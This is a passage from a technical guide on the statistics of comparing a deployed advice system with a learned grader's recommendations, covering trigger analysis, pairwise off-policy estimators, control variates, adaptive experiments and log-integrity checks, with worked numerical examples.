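
The waste comes from comparing the two groups' overall resolution rates, which adds chance variation from the agreement cases. Giving those cases zero weight removes that noise.

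| Data collected | Analysis | Exploratory serves | Standard error of Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undirected exploration | Zero weight for agreement cases | 1,000 | 1.00 points |
| A/B test, 10% on the grader-following policy | Difference in overall rates | 1,000 | 0.49 points |
| A/B test, 10% on the grader-following policy | Zero weight for agreement cases | 1,000 | 0.17 points |
| A/B test, even split | Difference in overall rates | 5,000 | 0.29 points |
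| A/B test, even split | Zero weight for agreement cases | 5,000 | 0.10 points |

With 10% of customers on the grader-following policy, the better analysis raises the chance of a significant result from about 17% to 85% without new data. With an even split, comparing overall rates would take about 870,000 cases to match zero weighting with 100,000.

So developers who explore at random should change what they serve, while those who already run A/B tests should record both recommendations in every case and change their analysis.

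### Triggered analysis

Companies that run online experiments have used this kind of analysis for years. *Diluted Treatment Effect Estimation for Trigger Analysis in Online Controlled Experiments* (Deng and Hu, 2015) describes how Microsoft tested Bing features. A feature "triggers" when it could change what the user sees. An improved weather result, for example, triggers only on searches about the weather. Some features triggered in less than 0.1% of traffic, and Microsoft required a triggered analysis for any feature that triggered in less than 20%.

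The analyst compares the two groups only where the feature triggered, then multiplies the difference by the trigger rate to get the effect on all traffic. Here, that effect is Δ = d × (mean gap within D). For the comparison to be fair, the system has to record when the feature would have triggered for control users, which is called counterfactual logging. An advice service therefore has to run the grader on every case, including those where the customer gets the advisor's choice.

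*Zero to Hero* (Deng, Kanai and colleagues, 2021) gives the rule of thumb that triggered analysis multiplies the variance by the trigger rate, so a 5% rate cuts the variance by a factor of about 20. By this rule, the variance in the running example should fall by a factor of 10. It actually falls by a factor of 8.7, because outcomes in D are close to a coin toss and therefore noisier than those elsewhere.

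Their own method is for experiments where nobody can tell who in the control group would have triggered, as when users must opt in to a new feature. People in the treatment group who never opted in can't have been affected. The analyst reweights the control group to resemble these people and compares the two groups' outcomes. The difference should be zero apart from chance, so the analyst can use it to cancel noise in the main comparison. In one real experiment, this reduced the variance by a factor of 60. But the method depends on correct reweighting, and an advice service that scores every case doesn't need the method.

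Scoring every case may take a lot of computation. In *Improving precision of A/B experiments using trigger intensity*, Das, Lee and Sinha (2024) address this problem at Amazon, where an experiment can include billions of observations per day. They consider a model that orders the pictures on a product page, and count an observation as triggered if the old and new models produce different orders. They check only a random sample of observations for each product and estimate the share that triggered, which they call the product's trigger intensity. The analysis then gives more weight to products with a higher intensity. Sampling introduces a bias that shrinks in proportion to the number of observations checked. On a live testing platform, the method had no detectable bias and reduced the standard error by 36.48%, about as much as having 2.5 times the data would.

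The more unevenly the triggers are spread across products, the more this method gains. From the variances that Das and colleagues derive, knowing every product's intensity, r, multiplies the variance by (average of r)² / (average of r²), if the remaining noise stays the same. If each product triggers either always or never, this factor equals d, and the gain is as large as for individual cases. If every product triggers 10% of the time, the factor equals 1 and there is no gain. An advice service that averages outcomes by customer before the analysis could likewise lose most of its advantage, since many customers may have a similar mix of agreements and disagreements.

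Multiplying by the trigger rate can also give the wrong answer when results are averaged by customer. In an example from Deng and Hu, a feature saves one user 100 milliseconds in one of two sessions and another user 20 milliseconds in one of ten. The average savings per session are 50 and 2 milliseconds, so the mean over users is 26. But multiplying the average saving in triggered sessions (60) by the average trigger rate (30%) gives 18. The formula fails because the user with the larger saving also triggers more often. The problem doesn't arise if Δ is an average over cases rather than customers.

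Zero weighting assumes that the experiment has no effect where the feature doesn't trigger. Deng and Hu recommend checking this by comparing the two groups on the untriggered data alone. The check is worth running but weak. With an even split in the running example, the difference between the two groups in the agreement region has a standard error of 0.31 points. If the grader-following system replied more slowly and this lowered value by half a point everywhere in that region, the true value difference would shrink from 0.5 points to almost nothing, and the check would detect the problem only about 37% of the time.

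### A theorem for any two policies

Triggered analysis treats each case as either affected or unaffected. In July 2026, Jeunen proved a more general result that also covers policies that choose advice at random.

Suppose an A/B test sends a share p of customers to policy π and the rest to policy π′. The difference in overall rates amounts to weighting each outcome by 1/p if the customer was in the first group and by −1/(1 − p) if in the second. Jeunen's estimator ignores the group and looks only at the advice:

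weight = (π(a|x) − π′(a|x)) / q, where q = pπ(a|x) + (1 − p)π′(a|x)

The denominator, q, is the propensity of the advice in the experiment as a whole. Both sets of weights lead to an unbiased estimate of Δ. If the two policies give advice a with probabilities α and γ, the average squared weight is larger in the standard analysis by

αγ / (p(1 − p)q²)

This is never negative, so with the best constant control variate, Jeunen's estimator never has a higher variance than the difference in overall rates, whatever the traffic split. Its variance is strictly lower if the policies sometimes give the same advice and the outcomes of that advice vary around the constant.

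For a deterministic advisor and grader, the theorem reduces to the zero-weight rule. Where they agree, α, γ and q are all 1, and with an even split the squared weight falls from 4 to 0. Where they disagree, either α or γ is 0 for any advice served, so the two sets of weights are the same, and all of the improvement comes from the cases where the advisor and grader agree.

The improvement can be just as large when policies overlap without ever agreeing completely. In the earlier example, the two policies recommend A to 80% and 60% of similar customers, and B to the rest. Splitting customers evenly between the policies reduces the average squared weight from 4 to 0.19. If outcomes for A and B are equally noisy, the variance is about 21 times smaller. The optimal allocation here, serving A and B equally often, would reduce the average squared weight only slightly more, to 0.16.

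The proof slightly overstates the reduction in variance. It uses the same constant for both methods, the one that suits Jeunen's estimator. But the difference in overall rates doesn't depend on any constant, and its variance equals the value given by its own best constant. In the running example, Jeunen's expression overstates the reduction by about 13%. The conclusion still holds, because the inequality is true for every constant.

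Jeunen's estimator requires the exact probability that each policy assigns to the advice served. This probability is easy to compute with five recommendations, but Jeunen warns that for long texts from a language model, where it is a product over every token, computing it can take a lot of computation or be numerically unstable.

### Simulations and replayed data

All of Jeunen's tests of the method are simulations. One simulated an A/B test with 5,000 users and between 10 and 5,000 possible actions, repeated 1,000 times. The new estimator always had a lower error than the difference in means, and its variance approached zero as the policies became more alike. Another simulated lists of 25 items chosen from 100. Without a control variate, the new estimator became worse than the standard analysis once the policies differed a lot. With a separate constant for each position in the list, it stayed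 better at every level of difference. Jeunen recommends reading the numbers as evidence of which method is better, not as predictions of the gain on a real platform.

Gupta and Maji's simulations separate the effect of better analysis from that of better data collection, and their true effect, about 0.005, is the same as in the running example. Gupta and Maji compared two randomized policies over 25, 50 or 75 actions with yes-or-no outcomes, used between 1,000 and 10,000 new cases, and ran each of 60 settings 500 times. Their best design sets a probability for every action and uses a fitted model as the control variate.

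| With 10,000 cases | Chance of a significant result | Chance of the wrong sign |
|---|---|---|
| Even split, difference in means | 6–10% | 23–32% |
| Even split, weights based on the advice | 15–20% | 15–23% |
| Best design | Below 40% | 5–13% |

The best design reached the same mean squared error as an even split with advice-based weights while using 39% to 51% of the traffic. Its error was 81% to 88% lower than that of the difference in means. Switching to advice-based weights, without changing which actions customers saw, therefore removed between half and three-quarters of that error. A simpler version with a constant control variate did nearly as well, needing 49% to 53% of the traffic.

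With a deterministic advisor and grader, the full saving from the weights would remain, but little of the saving from the new design would, because an even split within D is already close to optimal.

Power was below 40% because the experiments were small for such a small effect. With only 10,000 cases in the running example, an even split with zero weight for agreement cases would still give a significant result only about 35% of the time. Efficient methods reduce the data an experiment needs, but a difference of half a percentage point is still hard to detect with a few thousand customers. A team that adopts whichever policy looks better would choose correctly much more often than a team that waits for significance.

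Tucker and Joachims used real clicks to test the choice of new data. Yahoo! had shown news articles on its front page at random and recorded which ones users clicked. The researchers used these records to simulate a policy that never ran. For each visit, they drew an article from the new policy and kept the visit only if Yahoo! had shown that article. They used visits with 19 available articles, so about one visit in 19 matched.

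They took 900 cases from an old policy, added 100 from a policy of their choice, and estimated the value of a target policy from all 1,000. Adding the cases that best filled the gaps in the old log gave substantially less variance than adding cases at random, and also less than adding cases from the target policy itself. The advantage over the target policy disappeared when the target was nearly deterministic and very different from the old policy, as it is in a disagreement case. They found a similar advantage when evaluating three policies together, with about 9,000 old cases and 1,000 new ones.

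The clicks were real, but the researchers generated the policies at random and estimated the value of one policy at a time instead of the difference between two. The experiment supports choosing new data to fill gaps in the old log, but it does not show how large the gain would be for a grader that has learned something about the advice.

### Field results from search ranking

None of the studies in this section tested a learned grader of advice against a deployed advisor, and there appears to be no published test that did. The closest field evidence comes from search engines and online shops, where a new ranking model corresponds to the grader and the existing model to the advisor.

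*Harnessing the Power of Interleaving and Counterfactual Evaluation for Airbnb Search Ranking* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) describes two methods that Airbnb uses before its A/B tests. Airbnb's users typically travel only twice a year and may search for days before they book, so an A/B test takes weeks.

One of the methods is interleaving, which shows each user a mixture of both rankings. The system takes the next listing from each ranking in turn. If the two listings differ, they form a pair, and a coin toss decides which goes first. If they are the same, the system adds the listing without crediting either ranking. When a user books a listing from a pair, the ranking that supplied it wins. Listings on which the rankings agree therefore have zero weight by design, and since each user chooses between the two rankings directly, differences between users no longer add noise.

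Airbnb estimates that interleaving needs about one-fiftieth of the traffic of an A/B test for similar power. It tested a deliberately bad ranking that moved a random listing to the top. The A/B test took weeks to reach a conclusion, while interleaving detected the harm from one day of data on a fraction of the traffic. Zhang and colleagues also cite a 60-fold gain at Amazon, based on 10 experiments.

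These figures can't be compared directly with the factor of 8.7 above, because an interleaving win shows which listing a user preferred, not whether the ranking produced an additional booking. The user might have booked another listing anyway. Across 29 rankings that Airbnb tested both ways, interleaving and the A/B test agreed on the direction 82% of the time, and their estimates had a correlation of 0.6. Some of the mismatch must be noise in the A/B tests. Even so, a service that needs to know Δ can't treat a 50-fold gain in sensitivity as a 50-fold gain in information about Δ.

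In one mismatch, a new ranking gave up a little booking probability for another goal. The A/B test found no effect on bookings, but interleaving found a significant loss, because users who saw both rankings' listings side by side preferred the ones from the old ranking. An advice service that showed customers both recommendations would have the same problem, because it would learn which one customers prefer when they can compare them rather than which one works better for a customer who receives only one. Interleaving makes more sense for a service that offers a list of suggestions, as Microsoft's support bot did.

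Airbnb's other method is closer to an experiment on advice. Each user sees only one ranking, as in an A/B test, but the system computes both. When the user books a listing, the analysis compares the listing's positions in the two rankings and treats a difference of up to two places as a tie. The most sensitive metric of this kind needed about 100 times less traffic than an A/B test, and the combined metric that Airbnb relies on needed about 15 times less. Over 30 experiments, the combined metric had a correlation of 0.65 with the A/B results.

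The same experiments offer some direct support for discarding agreements. Zhang and colleagues split bookings by whether the two rankings had placed the listing similarly. The effect measured on the dissimilar placements correlated with the A/B result at 0.55, compared with −0.29 for the similar ones. With 30 experiments, −0.29 is not clearly different from zero, which is what we would expect if the data from similar placements were mostly noise.

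This method failed mainly when the two rankings differed greatly in how well they used a person's recent behaviour. The system computes both rankings from the same user history, so the ranking that used that history better could benefit from earlier clicks on the weaker one's results. A grader that reads the conversation so far could gain the same advantage if the advisor's earlier replies had drawn out the useful details. Keeping each conversation on one system after the first disagreement prevents this but makes D larger.

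## Reweighting the data for an unbiased estimate

After the experiment, the service has a log of 100,000 cases. In about 1,000 of them, it randomly gave the customer the grader's preferred advice. Sorting the log by whose choice the customer received and comparing the averages can favour the grader even if its advice never works.

### The error in a raw comparison

If every group resolves exactly its expected share of cases, the log contains:

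| Advice served | Cases | Resolved |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement region: the shared advice | 90,000 | 63,000 |
| Disagreement set: the grader's preferred advice | 1,000 | 550 |
| Disagreement set: the deployed advice | 9,000 | 4,500 |

The served advice matches the grader's choice in 91,000 cases, of which 69.84% ended in a solution. It matches the advisor's choice in 99,000 cases, of which 68.18% ended in a solution. The difference is about +1.7 percentage points, more than three times the true Δ of +0.5.

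The raw comparison can also have the wrong sign. If the grader's advice resolved only 45% of disagreement cases, Δ would be −0.5 points, but the raw comparison would still be +1.5. If it resolved none of them, Δ would be −5 points and the raw comparison would be +1.0.

This happens because disagreement cases are harder than the rest, and they make up a much larger share of the cases that match the advisor than of those that match the grader. The shares are 9.1% and 1.1%, compared with 10% of all cases. The easy cases on which both systems agree count in the grader's favor, while most of the hard ones count only against the advisor. More data would not help, because the shares would stay the same.

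Comparing the 1,000 exploratory serves with all other cases creates an error in the opposite direction and makes the grader look 13 points worse (55% against 68.2%).

Comparing the two groups within D gives the correct five-point gap only because e(x) is the same in every disagreement case. Suppose the service sets e(x) to 4% in one half of D, where both pieces of advice resolve 30% of cases, and to 16% in the other half, where both resolve 70%. The grader's advice would then resolve 62% of its cases and the advisor's 49%, although they work equally well in each half. The analysis has to account for the probability of serving each piece of advice.

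### The pairwise estimator

The variance calculations above already used the weights of the pairwise estimator. Jeunen and Ustimenko (2024), in *Δ-OPE*, introduced it because a team choosing between a new policy and the current one needs only the difference in their values. Without a control variate, it is

Estimated Δ = (1/n) × Σ δ(x,a) × Y / p(x,a)

The sum runs over all rows of the log, and a is the advice that the service gave in that row. As before, δ(x,a) is the grader-following policy's probability of giving that advice minus the advisor's, and p(x,a) is the experiment's probability of serving it. With e(x) at 0.1, the weights are:

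| Row | Weight for Δ | Weight for the grader-following policy | Weight for the advisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement region | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| D, grader's preferred advice served | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| D, deployed advice served | −1.11 | 0 | 1.11 |

The 550 successes of the grader's advice count for 5,500, and the advisor's 4,500 successes in D count for −5,000. Their sum is 500, and dividing it by 100,000 gives 0.005, the true Δ.

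The proof that the estimator is unbiased takes one line. In case x, the service gives advice a with probability p(x,a), so the expected contribution of the case is

Σ p(x,a) × δ(x,a)/p(x,a) × μ(x,a) = Σ δ(x,a) × μ(x,a)

where the sums run over the available advice. In a disagreement case, the right-hand side is μ(x,ag(x)) − μ(x,a0(x)), and in an agreement case it is zero. The average over all cases is Δ. Nothing in the argument depends on how hard the cases are or how e(x) varies between them. It does require that the recorded probabilities are correct, that they are above zero wherever δ is not zero, and that nothing except the recorded case influences the random draw.

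The other two columns of the table give each policy's value separately. The grader-following policy gets (63,000 + 10 × 550) / 100,000 = 68.5%, and the advisor gets (63,000 + 1.11 × 4,500) / 100,000 = 68%. The same proof applies to each estimate, with the policy's own probability in place of δ.

These two estimates share 90,000 outcomes, so they tend to be too high or too low together, and much of the error cancels in the difference. Jeunen and Ustimenko show that the estimated difference has a lower variance than the estimate of the new policy's value if the variance of the current policy's estimate is less than twice the covariance of the two estimates. In the running example, which meets this condition, the standard error is 0.27 points for the grader-following policy's value and 0.25 for the difference.

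An analyst would lose this advantage by computing a separate 95% confidence interval for each policy and declaring a difference only if the intervals did not overlap. The two estimates would then have to be at least 0.8 points apart, which would happen in only about 10% of experiments, whereas an interval for the difference itself would exclude zero in about 53%. In Jeunen and Ustimenko's simulations with 5, 10 and 15 possible actions, pairwise estimates also had more statistical power than separate ones.

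### What a control variate saves

The pairwise estimate still contains avoidable noise because the number of exploratory serves varies by chance. Suppose 1,050 customers in D get the grader's advice instead of 1,000, and the resolution rates are exactly 55% for the grader's advice and 50% for the deployed advisor's. Each success among the extra 50 serves has a weight of 10, so the estimate rises from 0.50 to 0.80 points, although the advice has not changed.

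Subtracting a constant m from every outcome before weighting removes most of this noise. If m is 1/2, a success counts as +1/2 and a failure as −1/2, so the contributions of extra serves nearly cancel. The estimate in the same unlucky experiment is then 0.53 points.

The constant introduces no bias because the weights average zero in every disagreement case:

e(x) × 1/e(x) − (1 − e(x)) × 1/(1 − e(x)) = 0

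Whatever the analyst subtracts from the outcomes of one piece of advice is therefore added back, on average, through the other. The subtraction lowers the standard error from 0.25 to 0.17 points, as much as having about 2.2 times the data would.

The best constant is the average outcome with each row weighted by the square of its pairwise weight. Here it is 0.545, and using it instead of 1/2 would reduce the variance by less than 1%. The choice matters more when nearly all outcomes are successes or nearly all are failures. For example, if the advice resolved 95% of disagreement cases, 0.95 would be much better than 1/2.

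Self-normalization, another common way to deal with an uneven number of serves, divides the weighted outcomes by the sum of the weights instead of by n. Doing this separately for the two pieces of advice within D turns each total into a weighted average, so the unlucky experiment gives exactly 55% and 50%.

Self-normalized estimates have a small bias because the divisor is random, but the bias shrinks faster than the standard error as data accumulate. *Adaptive Doubly Robust Off-Policy Evaluation for Ranking Policies under Diverse User Behavior* (2026) found that lower variance outweighed the bias in its tests, most clearly for long rankings with some extremely large weights. In a small subgroup, the estimate can be undefined. With 20 disagreement cases and an e(x) of 0.1, there is a 12% chance that nobody gets the grader's advice, and the formula then divides zero by zero.

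*Additive Control Variates Dominate Self-Normalisation in Off-Policy Evaluation* (Jeunen and Gupta, 2026) proves that self-normalizing a policy's estimated value is equivalent in large samples to subtracting a constant equal to that value, which is generally not the best constant. For the grader-following policy, self-normalization subtracts 0.685, the policy's average over all cases. The best constant is 0.55, because the weights vary only in D, where the policy resolves 55% of cases. By the paper's formula, self-normalization increases the variance by only about 4% here compared with using the best constant. The paper also notes that self-normalization remains a stable default in very small samples.

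Estimating the best constant from the experiment's own data also introduces a small bias, of the same order as that of self-normalization. Jeunen and Gupta remove this bias by cross-fitting, which means estimating the constant on one part of the data and applying it to the rest. Fixing m at 1/2 in advance avoids the bias and works almost as well in this example.

### Adding a model of outcomes

A constant treats all disagreement cases alike, but a model can predict which ones are hard. With a model as the control variate, the estimator is called doubly robust, and each disagreement case contributes the predicted gain plus a weighted correction for the model's error:

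m(x,ag(x)) − m(x,a0(x)) + δ(x,a) × (Y − m(x,a)) / p(x,a)

Suppose the model predicts 60% for the grader's advice and 50% for the advisor's, but the true values are 55% and 50%. The predicted gain is 10 points, twice the real one. The service gives the grader's advice one time in ten, and the average correction in those cases is 10 × (0.55 − 0.60) = −0.5. In the other cases, the average correction is zero. The expected contribution is therefore 0.10 + 0.1 × (−0.5) = 0.05, the true gain.

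Gupta and Maji prove that the estimate is unbiased for any predictions m(x,a) fixed in advance. The expected correction is Σ δ(x,a) × (μ(x,a) − m(x,a)), and adding the predicted gain, Σ δ(x,a) × m(x,a), cancels every term that contains m. The method is called "doubly robust" because a perfect model would also give the right answer if the propensities were wrong. In a randomized experiment the propensities are known, and the model is used to reduce variance.

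The reduction in standard error depends on how predictable the outcomes are. Suppose half of the disagreement cases are easy, with resolution rates of 85% for the grader's advice and 80% for the advisor's, and half are hard, with rates of 25% and 20%. A model that predicted these rates exactly would lower the standard error from 0.17 to 0.13 points.

The grader's own scores can serve as m if they are predicted resolution rates. They may be much too high for the advice the grader scores highest, but the correction removes that error on average. Developers can therefore use the information in the scores about which cases are easy or hard without assuming that the scores for the grader's own advice are accurate.

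A model trained in the ordinary way will use most of its capacity on the agreement region, which makes up 90% of the log but where the model's predictions don't affect the estimate. Jeunen recommends weighting each training row by the square of its pairwise weight. In the running example, the square is 100 for the grader's advice in D, about 1.2 for the advisor's advice in D, and zero in the agreement region. In a simulation built to favour this approach, with a simple model and a small group of predictable users, the weighting reduced the variance by 8% compared with ordinary training and by 75% compared with the best constant.

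To get the standard error, the analyst computes every row's contribution, including the zeros from the agreement region, and divides the standard deviation of these contributions by √n. Gupta and Maji point out that this leaves out the uncertainty in a model fitted on earlier data. Omitting it is correct because the model is fixed by the time the experiment starts.

### Changing propensities and pooled logs

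A short safety phase at a low e(x) can make the pooled estimate less precise. Suppose the service sets e(x) to 0.01 for the first 2,000 disagreement cases, yielding about 20 exploratory outcomes, and to 0.1 for the next 8,000, yielding about 800. If the analyst weights each outcome by its own propensity, the standard error of the gap within D is 2.7 points with the early phase and 1.9 without it.

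*Effective Evaluation Using Logged Bandit Feedback from Multiple Loggers* (Agarwal, Basu and colleagues, 2017) describes the same problem. In its toy example, a new policy resembles one of two old policies and differs sharply from the other. Dropping the sample from the dissimilar policy cuts the variance from 64.27 to 4.27.

Agarwal and colleagues propose the balanced estimator, which divides by the average propensity over all the pooled data, as Tucker and Joachims do when they add new data to an old log. In the two-phase example, the average propensity of the grader's advice is (2,000 × 0.01 + 8,000 × 0.1) / 10,000 = 0.082. Every exploratory outcome then has a weight of about 12, and the standard error is 1.8 points. Agarwal and colleagues prove that this estimator is unbiased and never has a higher variance than weighting each row by its own propensity. Dropping data can still give a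 lower variance, however. In their toy example, the balanced estimator's variance is about 12.4, compared with 4.27 from using the better sample alone.

Tucker and Joachims also point out that the balanced estimator works if at least one log gave the advice a nonzero probability, as when the service pools the experiment with the advisor's old log. Weighting by a row's own propensity requires every log to have done so.

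As with the old log, changes over time can bias the result. Suppose the grader's and the advisor's advice work equally well, but a product fault limits both to a 40% resolution rate in the early phase, and both reach 50% after engineers fix it. Nearly all of the grader's outcomes come from after the fix, so the balanced estimator would give the grader 49.8% and the advisor 47.8%, a false gap of almost two points.

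A more cautious analysis estimates the gap separately in each phase and then averages the results. The best average of independent estimates weights each by the inverse of its variance (Lai, Zou and Song, 2020, *Optimal Mixture Weights for Off-Policy Evaluation with Multiple Behavior Policies*). Here the early phase would get less than 3% of the weight. This weighting assumes that the true gap is the same in both phases, but it allows overall resolution rates to change.

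Lai and colleagues use half of the data to estimate the variances and the other half to estimate the value. In their simulated recommender system, this reduced precision when there was one old policy but helped with simple weighting when there were five. In a planned experiment, the analyst can avoid the split by calculating approximate variances from the propensities.

### Probabilities that respond to outcomes

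Propensities that change on a schedule are easier to handle than ones that depend on results. In *Confidence Intervals for Policy Evaluation in Adaptive Experiments*, Hadad, Hirshberg and colleagues (2019) simulate two options with identical outcomes. Each option gets half of the traffic for the first half of the experiment, and then the option with the higher average gets 90% of the remaining traffic.

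The simple average of an option's outcomes is too low in this experiment, even though the options are equally good. An option that starts with bad luck gets far fewer later observations to correct its average than one that starts with good luck.

Inverse propensity weighting removes this bias, provided each outcome's weight uses the option's probability at the time of the draw. The earlier proof then applies to each new case, given everything that has happened so far. But the estimate's precision now depends on early luck. The average of 1/propensity is about 1.6 for the option that gets more traffic and 6 for the other, so an unlucky start makes the variance nearly four times as large. Over many repetitions, the estimates form a mixture of a narrow distribution and a wide one, and an ordinary confidence interval can be misleading.

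Hadad and colleagues multiply each contribution by another weight that reduces the influence of periods when the propensity was low. They prove that, with suitable weights, the estimate divided by its standard error is approximately normal in large samples, even if the propensities never converge. The method does not help if the experiment stopped serving one option after a few cases.

Standard bandit algorithms can cause these problems. *Inference on the Value of Policy Improvement in Adaptive Experiments* (2026) notes that they typically assign inferior options with shrinking probabilities. LinUCB, a popular example, chooses the option with the highest optimistic prediction from a linear model. According to *Statistical Inference for Misspecified Contextual Bandits* (2026), popular algorithms such as LinUCB may never settle on a stable policy if their model of outcomes is wrong.

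Jeunen suggests a gentler form of adaptation that uses a balanced first stage to measure how noisy the outcomes are, then sets the second stage's traffic split accordingly. He argues that this is not peeking, because the split depends on variances and not on which policy looks better. For yes-or-no outcomes, however, the variance μ(1 − μ) depends on the success rate, so the split can still depend on how well each policy performs. The service should therefore still record and use the propensities of each stage.

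An outcome model can also learn during the experiment. In Hadad and colleagues' version of the doubly robust estimator, the prediction for each case uses only earlier cases, so a case's outcome cannot influence its own prediction. *Design-based theory for causal inference from adaptive experiments* (2026) proposes a similar adjustment that permits black-box models, even when the experiment is not adaptive.

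### Returning customers and missing outcomes

If the service randomizes customers instead of cases, the estimate stays the same, but the analyst should add up each customer's contributions and calculate the standard error from the variation between customers.

If the service randomizes each case separately, the correlation between a customer's outcomes matters much less, because a difficult customer's failures are spread over both systems in proportion to the systems' propensities. But advice in one case can then influence the next, so the average no longer describes what would happen if one system handled all of that customer's cases. Randomizing by customer is safer when customers return often.

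Missing outcomes can distort the estimate more. Suppose Y comes from a follow-up question. Customers who got the advisor's recommendation answer it 60% of the time if their problem is solved and 40% if it isn't. For the grader's advice, which takes more effort to follow, those rates are 60% and 30%. Among customers who reply, the resolution rate is 71% for the grader's advice and 60% for the advisor's. This apparent gap of 11 points is more than twice the real one.

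The overall reply rates are 46.5% and 50%. With 1,000 exploratory serves, that difference is about two standard errors, which is only a weak warning. Counting everyone who doesn't reply as unresolved would give resolution rates of 33% and 30%, which understates the gap.

It is better to choose an outcome the service can observe for everyone, such as whether the customer contacts it again about the same problem within 14 days. If only the customer knows the outcome, the service can pick one in five non-responders at random and try hard to reach them, for example by telephone. If nearly all of them answer, giving each of their replies a weight of five accounts for the non-responders who were not picked, by the same logic as inverse propensity weighting.

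When outcomes arrive late, each case needs a fixed waiting period. If the grader's advice and the advisor's advice would each eventually resolve half of the cases, but the grader's works in two days and the advisor's in ten, an analysis after one week would greatly favour the grader. The analyst should include a case only after its full waiting period has passed, even if its outcome is already known. Otherwise, quick successes enter the data before slow ones and before failures.

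### Advice that customers don't follow

The estimators compare the recommendations the service gave, whether or not customers followed them. Medical researchers call this an intention-to-treat analysis. It answers the question of what to deploy, because the service can choose what to recommend but can't make anyone comply, and a better recommendation doesn't help if nobody follows it.

Restricting the comparison to customers who followed the advice would undo the randomization. Suppose half of the disagreement cases are easy and half are hard, and both recommendations resolve 70% of the easy cases and 30% of the hard ones. Customers follow the advisor's recommendation equally often in both halves, but follow the grader's in 80% of easy cases and 20% of hard ones. Among followers, the grader's advice would resolve 62% of cases and the advisor's 50%, although the two are equally effective.

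Developers may still want to know how well the advice works when people follow it, perhaps because they plan to explain it more clearly. Suppose 40% of customers follow the grader's advice, and the other 60% do what they would have done if the service had given the advisor's recommendation. The five-point gap then comes entirely from the 40%, and the effect among them is 5/0.4 = 12.5 points. This calculation fails if the grader's message affects people who don't follow it, for instance by making them give up. It also doesn't show that the other 60% would benefit as much if a clearer explanation persuaded them.

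### Recalibrating and retraining the grader

The outcomes can also improve the grader, but the right weights depend on the intended use. Suppose the grader gives its preferred advice a score of 0.7 in 25,000 cases. It agrees with the deployed advisor in 20,000 of them, and the advice resolves 75% of those. It disagrees in the other 5,000, where its preferred advice would resolve 50%. The log contains outcomes for this advice in all 20,000 agreement cases but in only about 500 of the disagreement cases.

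| Rows used to recalibrate a score of 0.7 | Resolution rate |
|---|---|
| All matching rows, unweighted | 74.4% |
| All matching rows, with disagreement rows weighted by 10 | 70% |
| Disagreement rows only | 50% |

The weighted figure correctly predicts how often the grader-following policy will succeed at that score, and by this measure the grader looks perfectly calibrated. But a rule for overriding the advisor applies only in disagreement cases, where the same score is 20 points too high. To recalibrate the grader for such a rule, developers should group the disagreement cases by the grader's predicted gain and average the pairwise contributions in each group. Each average is an unbiased estimate of the gain from following the grader in that group.

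Retraining the whole grader to predict outcomes does not always require weights. Among cases that are alike in everything the service recorded, chance alone decided which advice each customer got, so a model flexible enough to fit every kind of case could learn from the unweighted rows. Real models fit some cases better at the expense of others, and the weights determine which. Weights for the grader-following policy favour accuracy across the cases that would arise under that policy, while squared pairwise weights favour accuracy in D.

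Developers can also train a policy directly by searching for the one with the highest weighted outcome. For data from several phases, *Off-policy Learning for Multiple Loggers* (2019) does this using the balanced estimator's average propensities.

Direct training needs to restrict the new policy to choosing between ag(x) and a0(x) in D and keeping a0(x) everywhere else. In every disagreement case, the other three of the five recommendations had a propensity of zero, so the log contains no evidence about them. If the developers code outcomes as failures and minimize the weighted total, a policy that gives only advice that was never served will have an estimated failure rate of zero.

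Jeunen and Ustimenko tested two policies on a short-video platform for 14 days. One was trained to maximize a cautious estimate of its gain over the production policy (the pairwise objective), and the other to maximize a cautious estimate of its own value (the ordinary objective). The measure they were trained to raise increased by 0.14% to 0.32% with the pairwise objective and by 0.04% to 0.27% with the ordinary one (95% confidence intervals). These intervals overlap, and the tests had different numbers of users (14.8 million and 6.4 million), so the results don't establish that the pairwise objective is better.

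Developers need separate data to evaluate a policy trained on the experiment's outcomes or a margin chosen after seeing them. Suppose the grader is no better than the advisor in any of the 20 kinds of disagreement, each with about 50 exploratory serves. If developers follow the grader in the kinds where it did better and evaluate this rule on the same rows, the rule will appear to gain about three points in D on average, or 0.3 points over all cases, even though its true gain is zero.

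A model used as a control variate can fail in a similar way. If it memorizes the experiment's outcomes, every correction is zero and the estimate is just the gain the model predicts.

Training on half the data and evaluating on the other half avoids the bias of reusing data, but raises the standard error from 0.17 to 0.24 points. Cross-fitting uses all the data for evaluation. Developers divide the customers into five groups, train on four, evaluate on the fifth, and rotate until they have evaluated on each group once. They should keep all of a customer's rows in the same group, because otherwise the model may be evaluated on customers it was trained on. The average result applies to the five policies this procedure produces, so a final grader trained on all the data still needs a test on new data if the decision is important.

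### Checks on the data

All of these estimators require an accurate log of what the service did. The simplest check is to compare the actual serving rates with the intended ones. If e(x) is 0.1 for 10,000 disagreement cases, the number of exploratory serves should be between about 940 and 1,060. Developers should also compare the rates by recommendation, customer group, day and software version, because errors can offset each other in the total.

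Some faults are too small for this check to detect. If the grader's advice times out in 5% of draws and the service falls back on the advisor's, the log will show about 950 serves of the grader's advice, which could easily be chance. These fallbacks are not random, since difficult requests may be the slowest. The service should log the advice it drew separately from the advice it delivered, and the analysis should group cases by the advice drawn.

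The average weights provide another check. The grader-following policy's weights should average one, and the pairwise weights should average zero. In the running example, the policy's average should fall between about 0.994 and 1.006, allowing for chance. If the log recorded an e(x) of 0.1 but the service used 0.05, that average would be 0.95, far outside the range.

With this error, the pairwise estimate would be −2.5 points without a control variate and +0.25 with m at 1/2. Self-normalizing within D would still give +0.5, because a uniform error in the propensities cancels. A large disagreement between these estimates is therefore a warning that the propensities may be wrong. The error does not fully cancel under self-normalization if it is larger in some cases than in others, and Jeunen lists sensitivity to wrong propensities among the questions that need more study.

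Developers should also replay the logged decisions. Running the frozen advisor, grader and randomization code on the stored cases should reproduce both recommendations, the propensity and, if the service saved the random seed, the draw. Where a model's output varies between runs, developers can still check that the stored scores lead to the stored choice. Mismatches often occur because a field changed between advice and logging, for example when staff updated a customer record.

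Finally, the service can run the experiment with the same advice in both arms. It draws an arm in each disagreement case as usual and sends the case through that arm's software, but gives a0(x) either way. The estimated difference should be zero apart from chance. If it isn't, something other than the advice differs between the arms, such as the delay before a reply or the share of outcomes that reach the log.

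An offline version of this test checks the standard errors. The analyst takes an old log, randomly assigns the two arms 1,000 times as the experiment does, and calculates a 95% confidence interval each time. About 50 of the intervals should exclude zero. The number will be higher if the service randomizes by customer but the analysis treats each customer's cases as independent. With five disagreement cases per customer and a correlation of 0.2 between their outcomes, it would be about 140.

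## What the data cannot say where grader and advisor agree

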